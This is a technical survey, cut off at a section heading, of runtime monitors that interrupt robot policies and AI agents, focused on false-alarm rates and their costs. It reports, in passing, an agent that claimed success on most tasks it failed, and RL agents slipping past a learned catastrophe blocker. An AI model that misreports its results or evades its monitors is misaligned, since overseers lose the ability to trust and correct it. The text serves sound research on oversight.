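# Runtime monitors that intervene on learned policies, and what false interventions cost

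## What a runtime monitor does and how its mistakes are counted

A runtime monitor is a check that runs alongside a learned policy and can interrupt it. The policy chooses each action based on what it has observed so far. It might be a neural network steering a robot arm, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, or a chat assistant writing replies. A run is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of every observation and action in a run. The monitor reads the trajectory as it grows and triggers an intervention when the run starts to resemble runs that ended badly.

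Engineers add such a check because learned policies encounter situations that their training did not cover, and because a policy's own report of how it is doing can be nearly worthless. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested an agent that operates a desktop computer on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 tasks and reported success on 64 of them. An outside check can catch some of these failures, but it will also interrupt some runs that were going fine, and those interruptions have drawbacks.

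### One run, step by step

One of the real-hardware tests in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) requires a mobile robot to push a chair into place. Using a policy learned from human demonstrations, the robot observes the scene, predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, then repeats the process. Consecutive predictions overlap in time, so the monitor measures the distance between them over the moments they share. The distance is large if, for example, the earlier prediction goes left and the new one goes right. Because the policy samples its predictions at random, the monitor draws a batch of them each time and compares the batches. It adds each new distance to a running total. This total is the failure score, which indicates at each step how likely or how far advanced a failure is.

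Agia recorded ten successful runs of the chair task and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their final totals. When a new run's total exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot stops. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past runs, can turn such a percentile into a bound on false alarms, provided new runs resemble the old ones.

For software agents only the ingredients differ. The monitor that Kumar and colleagues built combines six signals at each step, among them how much text the agent is producing, how unusual the change on the screen is, and whether the agent's reasoning contains phrases like "not working". The combined signal S feeds a total W by the rule

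W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5).

The subtraction lowers the total during normal work, so the total recovers after one odd step but builds up over a string of them. When the monitor caught a failure, it raised the alarm a median of 31 steps before the run ended, which leaves time to hand the planning to a stronger model.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design that keeps no total and raises an alarm at the first step where a safety signal drops below a fixed threshold. One bad reading is enough to trigger it, so longer runs give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

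### What an alarm sets off

| Intervention | What happens | Cost when the run was going well |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The action does not execute and the policy must find another | A lost step, or the whole task if there is no other route |
| Undo | The system returns to an earlier state | Repeated work; some actions, such as a sent email, have no undo |
| Warn | A message enters the policy's input | Extra steps, and perhaps a working plan abandoned |
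| Reset | The run starts again | All progress so far |
| Hand over | A backup controller or a stronger model continues | A slower or dearer substitute |
| Pause and ask | A person decides | Waiting time and the person's attention |
| Refuse | The assistant declines or stops its answer | A legitimate request goes unanswered |

The harm from false interventions is easiest to measure when a monitor refuses tasks outright. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails, which are monitors that check an agent's instructions or plans for danger. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. One guardrail wrongly flagged 26.76% of those tasks, and completion fell to 45.15%. Removing 26.76% of the tasks at random would have lowered completion to 45.3%, so false refusals account for nearly all of the drop in this setting. Giving the same guardrail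 the camera image cut its false alarms to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, which is again almost exactly what random removal at that rate would produce. Some guardrails also slow the agent down whether or not they flag anything.

The attention that false alarms take up is harder to measure. A reviewer has to read each one before dismissing it, and people who see many of them stop responding. In *ConfGuard*, a paper on agents that schedule industrial maintenance, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) name nuisance alarms as the reason operators switch off condition monitoring.

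The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes the controls and pulls up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It monitors a human pilot rather than a learned policy, but the trade-off is the same. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system's designers ranked their requirements, from first to last: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore made it wait until an alert pilot would already have reacted. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with elevator doors, where failing to detect a person in the way is the worse error and a false alarm is tolerable because people can usually take the stairs.

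The same alarm can thus do little harm or a lot, depending on the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that changing only the response, and not the alarm, can improve the outcome of robot runs. Whether intervening helps overall depends on how many failing runs it saves for each good run it spoils, which detection figures alone do not measure.

### The older idea of a trusted backup

Control engineers had a version of this arrangement long before today's learned policies. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller without safety guarantees runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) says the monitor should reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command, even a doubtful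 one. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a backup based on the older 747's control laws can handle.

In Simplex, the switching rule comes from a model of the physics. As long as that model holds, the monitor misses no dangers, but it takes over earlier than necessary when the safe region engineers can compute is smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues note that it may be much smaller. A learned monitor instead scores how closely a situation resembles past data. It misses some dangers and raises some false alarms, and engineers have to count these errors to know how often they occur. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, argue that monitors learned straight from data need many examples and tend to be less accurate than monitors that reason over a model of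 the system. They have a stake in this comparison because their own method uses such a model, but their reasoning is plausible.

The backup also changes, because nobody has a verified simple controller for writing code or answering questions. The closest substitute is to stop, which may not be safe halfway through a database migration. Even where a good backup exists, one false alarm can take the learned controller out of use for the rest of the mission. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the simple controller stays in charge after a switch. Their version can return control to the learned controller.

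### Two error rates and a summary score

A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have turned out well without intervention, and a false intervention is any intervention that alarm triggers. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good runs on which the monitor raises an alarm at any point. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of failures it doesn't flag. Calculating either rate requires runs whose outcome without intervention is known. Once a monitor has stopped a live run, nobody can observe that outcome, which is why much of the evidence comes from recorded runs.

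In the chair test, Agia's consistency score flagged eight of ten failed runs and one of ten good ones, for a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With only ten good runs, each false alarm adds ten points to the false-alarm rate, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

Both rates also change with the threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one monitor at two settings on recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The strict setting raised no false alarms but caught 11.3% of failures. The looser setting caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic resets and the loose one for alerting a person, which sensibly matches the threshold to how disruptive the intervention is.

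Researchers report the AUROC to compare failure scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can mislead because researchers often compute it from completed runs, whose final length is unknown while a monitor can still intervene. The full-run score of Kumar and colleagues reached 0.828, but counting the tokens (word fragments) that the agent had written reached 0.802, because failed runs lasted 2.4 times as long as successful ones. With alarms during the run and the same 10% ceiling on false alarms, the combined score caught 41% of failures and the token count caught 34%.

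### Why most alarms can be false

Neither error rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. That also depends on failure prevalence, the share of runs that fail when nobody intervenes. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 runs and 1% of them fail. A monitor that detects 90% of failures, with a 5% false-alarm rate, raises 90 correct alarms on the 100 failing runs and 495 false ones on the 9,900 good runs. About 85% of its alarms are wrong. In general, with prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

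p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

For even odds in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The desktop agent's measured rates show the same effect. Its monitor detected 42.3% of the 71 failures and raised alarms on 6.6% of successes, or roughly 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About two in five alarms were therefore false, even though a fifth of all runs failed. With the same rates but only 1% of runs failing, about 94% of alarms would be false.

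Improving the policy therefore makes the monitor's alarms less trustworthy. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on two language models solving mathematics problems, one of which got 90% right and the other 26%. If each model had the invented monitor from the example above, which detects 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct answers, a third of the alarms on the stronger model would be false, against about 2% on the weaker one.

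A high failure rate among runs can make a monitor look better than it is, just as a low one can make it look worse. On the SWE-agent runs, 86.4% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but *Automata from Agent Traces* reports a lift of only 1.02 in its main test on those runs. Lift normally means the share of correct alarms divided by the share of runs that fail. If the paper uses it that way, most of the recorded runs failed, and random alarms would have been correct nearly as often.

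*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for language-model agents, across four combinations of dataset and monitor, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe trajectories. These figures are shares of alarms, not false-alarm rates, and they depend on the mix of safe and unsafe runs in those datasets. Where unsafe runs are rarer, a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would not have separated false alarms from genuine ones, because both had similar scores.

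### Errors per action and errors per run

Many monitors judge single actions, and their developers report the share of good actions that the monitor flags. Even when this share is small, the monitor can interrupt a large share of good runs, because each run contains many actions. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of good actions and its errors are independent. The probability that it flags nothing in a good run of 100 actions is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so it interrupts about 39% of these runs. It would interrupt about 5% of good 10-action runs and 92% of good 500-action runs. To interrupt only 5% of good 100-action runs, it would need to wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 good actions.

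In practice, errors are seldom independent. If a harmless command resembles a dangerous one, the monitor may flag it every time, so the false alarms are concentrated in the runs that use that command. With the same average of 0.5% per action, the share of 100-action runs interrupted could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. It would be 0.5% if every false alarm fell in runs where all 100 actions were flagged, and 50% if no run had more than one false alarm.

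One error can also cause the next. Arunkumar and colleagues built a monitor that compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with the recent estimates it has accepted. If it wrongly rejects a reading, it compares later readings with an out-of-date history and may reject those too. When they chose a threshold to flag 5% of healthy readings taken one at a time, the running monitor flagged 14% of them on one of their engine datasets. Setting the threshold on whole trajectories instead reduced the share to 2.7% across all their test data.

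False alarm rates per action and per run cannot be compared directly. A coding monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per action may interrupt far more good work than a robot monitor with a rate of 5% per run, or less, depending on how long the runs are and how the errors cluster. False alarms also differ in their consequences, since an agent can often work around one blocked command, while an alarm that halts a robot may end the attempt.

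## Monitors trained on past failures, tested on recorded runs

The chair test's monitor used a threshold based on successful runs alone, but many other monitors also learn from failures. Developers collect successful and failed runs, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use its output as the failure score. They then count its errors on recorded runs held out of training. Labelling is the hard part, because a monitor has to decide at every step and usually the only label is whether the whole run succeeded. Much of a failed run may have gone well.

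### Fear models, takeovers and human interventions

One early solution treated a fixed number of steps before each catastrophe as dangerous. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) applied it to agents that learn video games by trial and error. These agents train on a store of recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store, so the agent forgets the danger and repeats the mistake.

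To break this cycle, Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model, on a separate store that keeps the dangerous states. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer, where k is called the fear radius. With a radius of 20, a game lost at step 200 adds 20 dangerous states and 180 safe ones. The fear model draws half its training examples from each buffer and learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.

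The radius is a guess about when the trouble began. If it is too small, the fear model reacts only when the catastrophe is already inevitable, and Lipton and colleagues found that the model did not seem to help in that case. If it is too large, harmless states end up in the danger buffer. Drawing half the examples from each buffer also inflates the model's output. If only 1% of states are dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% chance of danger, so setting the alarm threshold as if 0.5 meant an even chance would produce far too many alarms.

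The fear model never takes control. Its output lowers the value that the agent learns to assign to an action:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action leads to, max Q is the agent's estimate of the best future reward from there, F is the fear model's output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unjustified fear can lower reward here too, by driving the agent away from high-reward states, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.01. It is less reassuring for tasks where a good policy must often operate close to danger, such as driving in dense traffic, because ε is then large.

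*Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), added a recovery policy that can take over from the task policy. When the task policy proposes an action, a learned risk model estimates the chance that the action will eventually lead to a violation of a safety constraint. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy, which is trained only to reduce this risk, acts instead. The risk model is trained first on recorded violations and then on the agent's own experience. This resembles Simplex, with learned parts in place of the verified backup and the physics-based switching rule.

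People can also supply the labels by stepping in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A classifier then learned to imitate the blocks and replaced the person. It prevented every catastrophe when they were simple to recognise, but some more complex ones got through because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to robots. Their monitor learns from deployments in which a person takes over when needed, and it predicts future states so that it can raise an alarm before a failure occurs.

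A human intervention is timestamped, so it shows when the monitor should have raised an alarm. But it records a person's judgement rather than an outcome. If the person stepped in needlessly, a monitor trained on that intervention learns to do the same, and a test against the person's decisions would count the needless alarm as correct.

### Failure signals inside a robot policy

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, so one policy can attempt many tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of attempts at new tasks. A monitor is therefore most useful on new tasks, for which nobody has recorded failures yet.

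In that paper, Gu, Ju and colleagues looked for signs of failure that different tasks share. At each step they took the vector from the policy's last internal layer, just before the policy converts it into a movement. When they plotted these vectors in two dimensions, those from failing runs of different tasks fell in the same region. One run began outside this region and moved into it when the robot dropped a pot.

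The SAFE monitor is a small network that converts these vectors into a failure score. One version scores each step separately between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, so the total can only grow. The other reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Both learn from run-level labels, so every step of a failed run serves as an example of failure.

The main simulated test used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as mugs and pots. Gu and colleagues kept three of the ten tasks out of training and repeated the test with three random choices of which to keep out. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the adding version of SAFE reached an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, while the best rival, which compares each vector with its nearest neighbours among recorded ones, reached 0.74. Both reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, so SAFE's advantage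 is that it carries over better to new ones.

These averages hide large differences between policies. On new tasks, the consistency score from the chair test scored highest of any method with the policy π0-FAST (0.85) but did worse than guessing with the closely related π0 (0.48). With π0, measuring the spread among ten sampled movements (0.75) beat SAFE (0.73). Results for one policy therefore don't reliably show which monitor suits another, even when the tasks are the same.

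*SAFE* uses conformal prediction to turn scores into alarms, with a threshold that changes during the run. Later researchers tested SAFE at such thresholds when comparing it with their own method.

### Good steps in failed runs

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to mark on video where each failure began. On average, the failure began 40% of the way through a failed run with the policy OpenVLA and 48% with π0. Run-level labels mark all the steps before that point as failures, although the robot was still working normally. A monitor trained on these labels learns to raise its score during normal work.

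When Park and colleagues trained a monitor with the same label on every step of a run, balanced accuracy for both policies was about 19 points lower than with their own method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs that pass without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

Their method also needs only run-level labels, but it compares the peaks of the score. For each pair of a failed run and a successful one, the training penalty is

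max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is a margin. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 1, the penalty disappears only if the failed run peaks at 1 and the successful run stays at 0 throughout. Since a single step has to stand out in the failed run, the network can leave the normal steps low. Pushing down the peak of the successful run targets false alarms directly, because one crossing of the threshold is enough to interrupt a run.

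A further penalty makes the timing more precise. It treats the step where a failed run's score rises most steeply as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. Used alone, this penalty gives a balanced accuracy of only 58% for OpenVLA, because the steepest rise is a poor guide to when the failure began until the network can tell failed runs from successful ones. Comparing peaks alone gives 82.5%, and combining the two gives 84.3%.

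Park and colleagues recorded 500 runs for each simulated policy. They trained the monitors on 210, set thresholds with another 35, and tested on 105 runs of familiar tasks and 150 runs of new ones. For the real robot arm, they had 160 runs in each of two task groups, and they staged no disturbances to make the policy fail. The balanced accuracies on new tasks were as follows.

| Policy and tasks | Comparing peaks | SAFE, adding version |
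|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 89.2% | 80.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| π0.5, moving cubes (real arm) | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| π0.5, kitchen objects (real arm) | 97.2% | 87.8% |

The new method leads in every row, but not always by a meaningful margin. On VLABench, a nearest-neighbour comparison reached 70.4%, and the new method's lead over it was smaller than the variation in results between different choices of held-out tasks. On the real arm, each test on new tasks consisted of 40 runs of a single task.

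Each point of balanced accuracy below 100% means two points of error, split between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. For OpenVLA, the two rates add up to 33 points. Park and colleagues don't report them separately, but for π0 they also give an accuracy weighted by how often the policy succeeds, 92.1%, which allows a rough estimate. If π0 succeeded on the new tasks about as often as it did overall (84.2%), the monitor caught about 85% of failures and raised alarms on 6% or 7% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, that would mean about 134 correct alarms and 56 false ones.

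Park and colleagues' monitor takes about a thousandth of a second because it uses numbers that the policy computes anyway. They also tried asking a general vision-language model at every step whether the robot was failing, and counted the run as a failure if any answer was yes. This gave a balanced accuracy of 71% but took 2.3 seconds per step, which is too slow for a moving arm. They acknowledge that a monitor that uses only the policy's internal action signals may miss failures of perception, where the robot misreads the scene but moves confidently.

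### Deciding when a failure began

An alarm at any point in a failed run counts as a detection in these tests, even if it comes long after the robot has dropped the object or before anything has gone wrong. Park and colleagues therefore compared the time of each correct alarm with the time GPT-5.2 had marked as the start of the failure. Their alarms came slightly early, by 2–8% of the run's length on average. The adding version of SAFE was late in three of four settings, by 27% of the run in the worst case. Its total takes time to build up, and it is trained to give higher totals later in a failed run, regardless of when the failure happened.

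These comparisons depend on what "the start of the failure" means. GPT-5.2 had to mark the earliest frame with an irreversible mistake, or with behaviour that was clearly beyond recovery and that the robot was not correcting. Four researchers checked 76 of its markings and agreed with them in 90.7% of their judgements. Because the researchers saw the model's answer and only had to accept or reject it, this check was easier to pass than one in which they marked the videos independently.

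In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) defined failure differently. They went through 1,500 LIBERO-10 runs frame by frame, 500 for each of three policies, and marked the first clear departure from the task, such as missing the object or standing still. If the robot recovered and finished the task, they marked that moment of recovery too. The steps between the two marks count as failing even though the run succeeded.

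The choice between these definitions affects the number of false interventions. Suppose a robot misses a cup, tries again and picks it up. A monitor trained on departures should raise an alarm at the miss, and that alarm would count as correct under the *FailureSpot* labels. But it is a false alarm judged by the outcome of the run, and resetting the robot would waste a run that was about to succeed. A monitor trained on irreversible mistakes should not raise an alarm here, but when it does raise one, it may be too late to do more than prevent further damage. The best time to intervene is somewhere between the departure and the irreversible mistake, and neither kind of label marks it.

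Coding agents can also recover after showing signs of failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* identified eight states from which such SWE-agent runs could recover, with a recovery rate of 95.7% within two steps. If this result holds, a monitor that waited two more steps before acting would avoid some false interventions with little downside.

Labelling every frame is laborious, so Ma and colleagues designed their monitor to need few of these labels. It first learns from rough labels that a formula computes from the robot's movements. The formula gives a higher failure score when successive movement plans disagree and when the movements are large. The method then selects the runs on which the monitor is least certain, at most about 22, and a person labels them step by step.

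With π0, the *FailureSpot* monitor separated failing steps from normal ones on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.905. The AUROC was 0.783 when Ma and colleagues instead picked the runs to label at random, and SAFE reached 0.766. However, a monitor can raise its step-level AUROC just by tracking elapsed time, because failing steps come late in a run. Suppose 18.6% of runs fail, as they did with π0, every failure begins halfway through, and all runs are equally long. A monitor that only counted steps would then score about 0.78. The *FailureSpot* monitor clearly does better than this baseline, but SAFE does not.

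The monitor performs worse when it has to judge whole runs, which is closer to the decision to intervene. On new tasks, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.818 with π0 and 0.826 with π0-FAST, but only 0.561 with OpenVLA, not far above guessing. SAFE's adding version scored 0.545 with OpenVLA in this comparison, down from 0.735 in its developers' own test. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested on seven, whereas Gu and colleagues trained on seven and tested on three. If so, monitors of this type need failures from a fairly wide range of tasks before they transfer to new ones. *FailureSpot* gives no false-alarm rate or detection rate at a working threshold, so its results are little help in estimating how often the monitor would interrupt good work.

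### Loops in the traces of software agents

A software agent leaves a trace of messages and commands. *Automata from Agent Traces* reduces each message to a type of activity, such as searching, editing or running code, and builds an automaton with one state per activity plus a starting state. The automaton for SWE-agent has 25 states. It stores how often each activity follows another, and the monitor replays a live run through it in a few microseconds. The monitor's main signal is the cycle rate, which measures how much the run loops. Failed SWE-agent runs contain about 55 loops on average, compared with 25 in successful ones. The labels are again the outcomes of whole runs.

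In the SWE-agent dataset, 84.3% of runs failed. The paper does not report the false-alarm rate, but readers can calculate it using this figure.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures caught | Alarms that are correct | Good runs with an alarm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 72% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

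The loose setting, with a threshold of 0.750, would interrupt almost three quarters of the good runs. The monitor's main version catches even more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* rates it by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Its score of 0.904 is slightly lower than the 0.914 it would get by raising an alarm on every run.

The strict setting, with a threshold of 0.957, is more promising. It raised no false alarms in the test, but only about 63 of the about 400 test runs were successful, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

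The trade-off is this steep partly because SWE-agent fails in two different ways. In 44% of failures, it gets stuck in a loop of edits, with an average cycle rate of 0.924. In the other 56%, it submits a wrong solution early, after a short and orderly run with a cycle rate of 0.755. To catch these early submissions, a monitor that looks for loops needs a threshold so low that most good runs also cross it.

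The monitor did better on airline requests than on retail requests in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. For airline requests, it caught 79.2% of failures and 76.0% of its alarms were correct, which implies alarms on about 37% of good runs. For retail requests, it caught 60.0% of failures and only 31.0% of its alarms were correct, which implies alarms on about 65% of good runs. It was therefore more likely to raise an alarm on a good retail run than on a failing one. On SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, it raised an alarm on every run.

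A classifier that also uses message lengths and error rates for each activity does better than the loop rule, with an AUROC of 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs. But a monitor has to act before the run is complete. The same kind of features give an AUROC of only 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, which is close to where the loop rule typically fires.

### Rescued runs and unfamiliar failures

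A recording shows how a run ended without intervention, but not whether intervening would have changed the outcome. The estimate for π0 is 134 correct alarms and 56 false ones in 1,000 runs. If every false alarm ruined a run that would have succeeded, the intervention would have to rescue 42% of the failing runs it interrupted to break even. If a false alarm only paused the robot for a second, hardly any rescues would be needed. Some alarms come too late for any rescue. For example, a monitor that recognises a broken glass on the floor detects failures very accurately but can't prevent them. When researchers replayed runs from the moment of the alarm, a SAFE-style monitor did poorly as a rule for when to intervene.

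Park and colleagues did run one experiment with a live policy. At each decision, π0 proposed several movements, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. Success on LIBERO-10 rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, which suggests that the score contains useful information about what to do next. The experiment does not measure the harm from false alarms, because the robot never stopped and a wrong score only replaced one plausible movement with another.

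Tests on new tasks also do not settle how a monitor handles new kinds of failure, because a robot can fail at a new task in a familiar way, such as dropping a mug much as it dropped a pot. Evidence from different policies suggests that unfamiliar failures are a real problem. Ma and colleagues found that π0 tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST swings its arm about, and OpenVLA often freezes. Their rough movement formula, which treats large and inconsistent movements as signs of failure, worked reasonably well on its own for π0-FAST, with a step-level AUROC of about 0.71. For π0 it scored about 0.34, so it tended to rank normal steps as more suspicious than failing ones.

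Loops are an equally unreliable sign of failure outside coding. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, successful runs on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena contained more loops than failed ones, 9.9 against 6.4, probably because an agent has to go back and forth to explore a website. A monitor trained on coding failures to treat loops as a warning sign would interrupt successful web runs more often than failed ones. Retraining a policy could also make a monitor unreliable within a single field, since the new version may stop making the recorded mistakes and start making others. Detectors that learn only from successful runs need no record of failures, but they have to treat unfamiliar behaviour as a warning sign, even when it is harmless.

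## Monitors trained only on successful runs, tested on recorded runs

Recorded failures are scarce because a good policy rarely fails and provoking failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Even a simple task can also go wrong in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show that one policy for putting a square nut on a peg sometimes never picked up the nut, sometimes dropped it early or late, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. A classifier trained on dropped nuts may not recognise a tilted one.

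Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones because developers already test policies before deploying them. A monitor can learn from successful runs what a normal run looks like and raise an alarm when a new run departs from it. Such a departure is only indirect evidence of failure, so the monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what it measures. Three monitors for robots that imitate human demonstrations measure different things. Sentinel checks the robot's planned movements and a video of its progress, FAIL-Detect mostly checks what the robot observes, and FIPER checks observations and plans together.

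### Sentinel: consistent plans and visible progress

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined the consistency score from the chair test, which measures how far consecutive plans disagree, with a vision-language model that watches the robot. The score compares batches of up to 256 plans because a task often has several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. One of its distance measures is

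distance = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b),

where a and a′ come from the old batch, b and b′ come from the new one, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both batches contain the same mix of left and right plans, the terms cancel and the distance is about 0. If every old plan goes left and every new one goes right, the distance approaches 2.

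The vision-language model is meant to catch failures in which the plans stay consistent, such as confidently putting an object in the wrong place. It receives about one image per second from the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt instructs it to write questions about the movements in the video, answer them, and then decide whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds to respond on average, so Agia and colleagues queried the model only twice per run and used the consistency score to detect urgent problems. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does.

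For each simulated task, they set the consistency threshold from 50 successful runs. They then replayed recorded runs, many of them from scenes that differed from the demonstrations. In one of these tasks, two robot arms close the lids of a box that varies in size. In another, the arms lay a cloth over a box that varies in position. Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successful runs with an alarm.

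| Task | Consistency score | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Covering a box (simulated) | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real, 20 runs) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The consistency score does well on the box lids because the robot tends to fail erratically there, for example by colliding with a lid. It also raises alarms sooner than the vision-language model. With boxes of unfamiliar size and a 24-second time limit, its alarms came after 14.7 seconds on average, compared with 21.0 for the vision-language model. In the chair test, the averages were 9.8 and 12.9 seconds.

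The figures for the vision-language model are probably optimistic, because Agia and colleagues used a different model for each simulated task. GPT-4o, which they used for the lid task, flagged 95% of successful runs in the cloth task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used for the cloth task, flagged 65% of successful runs in the lid task. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may be more consistent across tasks, but a developer would still have to check the false-alarm rate on each task.

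The consistency score also depends on how often the policy replans. In a third simulated task, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the score caught 95% of failures when the robot carried out 8 steps between plans, but only 61% when it carried out 2. Plans made 2 steps apart look alike even in a failing run, because so little changes between them.

### FAIL-Detect: a learned score and a moving threshold

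Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each step and compares it with a threshold for that step. The most reliable of the scores they tried, logpZO, uses a network trained on successful demonstrations to transform observations gradually into normally distributed noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from the centre of this distribution than familiar ones. The probability density of a transformed observation Z is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so the monitor uses ‖Z‖² as the failure score.

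Another strong candidate was random network distillation, which detects novelty with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its outputs have no meaning of their own. The predictor network learns to reproduce those outputs on data from successful runs. The score for a new input x is the distance between the two outputs:

score(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖.

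The predictor can match the target only on inputs similar to its training examples. On an unfamiliar input, its output is usually wrong, which raises the score. FAIL-Detect squares the distance between the two outputs and gives the networks both the observations and the planned movements.

Scores also vary during a normal run, for example when the robot grasps something. FAIL-Detect therefore sets its threshold at each step to the average score of successful runs at that step, plus a margin set by conformal prediction. This threshold can be low early in a run, whereas Sentinel triggers an alarm only when its consistency total exceeds a value close to the highest final total of the successful runs.

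Xu and colleagues tested both fixed and moving thresholds on the consistency score. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average. The fixed threshold raised its alarms at step 352 on average, and the moving one at step 119. In all eight simulated settings, the fixed threshold's average alarm came after the average successful run had finished, so a simple time limit might have caught many of the same failures. The moving threshold raised alarms earlier in every setting, but in three of the eight it lowered the accuracy measure they used for this comparison.

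The consistency score is also slow to compute. With 256 plans, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left the consistency score out of their tests on real robots.

For each of four simulated tasks, the tests used 1,000 runs in familiar scenes and 2,000 in which the camera shifted up by 10 cm partway through. On a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, they used 20 to 50 runs per setting. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate added up to roughly 50 points. A developer who has to choose one score in advance can expect somewhat lower accuracy, because these averages use the best score for each setting.

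Their other accuracy measure needs care. It is defined as

weighted accuracy = s · (detection rate) + (1 − s) · (1 − false-alarm rate),

where s is the share of runs that succeed. False alarms therefore count least when the policy is good, which is when most runs are at risk of one. On a task where the robot moves a can, the policy succeeded in 98% of familiar runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score 98%. Random network distillation reached 1.00 on this task at some thresholds. After rounding, that is compatible with alarms on as many as a quarter of the good runs.

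### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and uncertain plans

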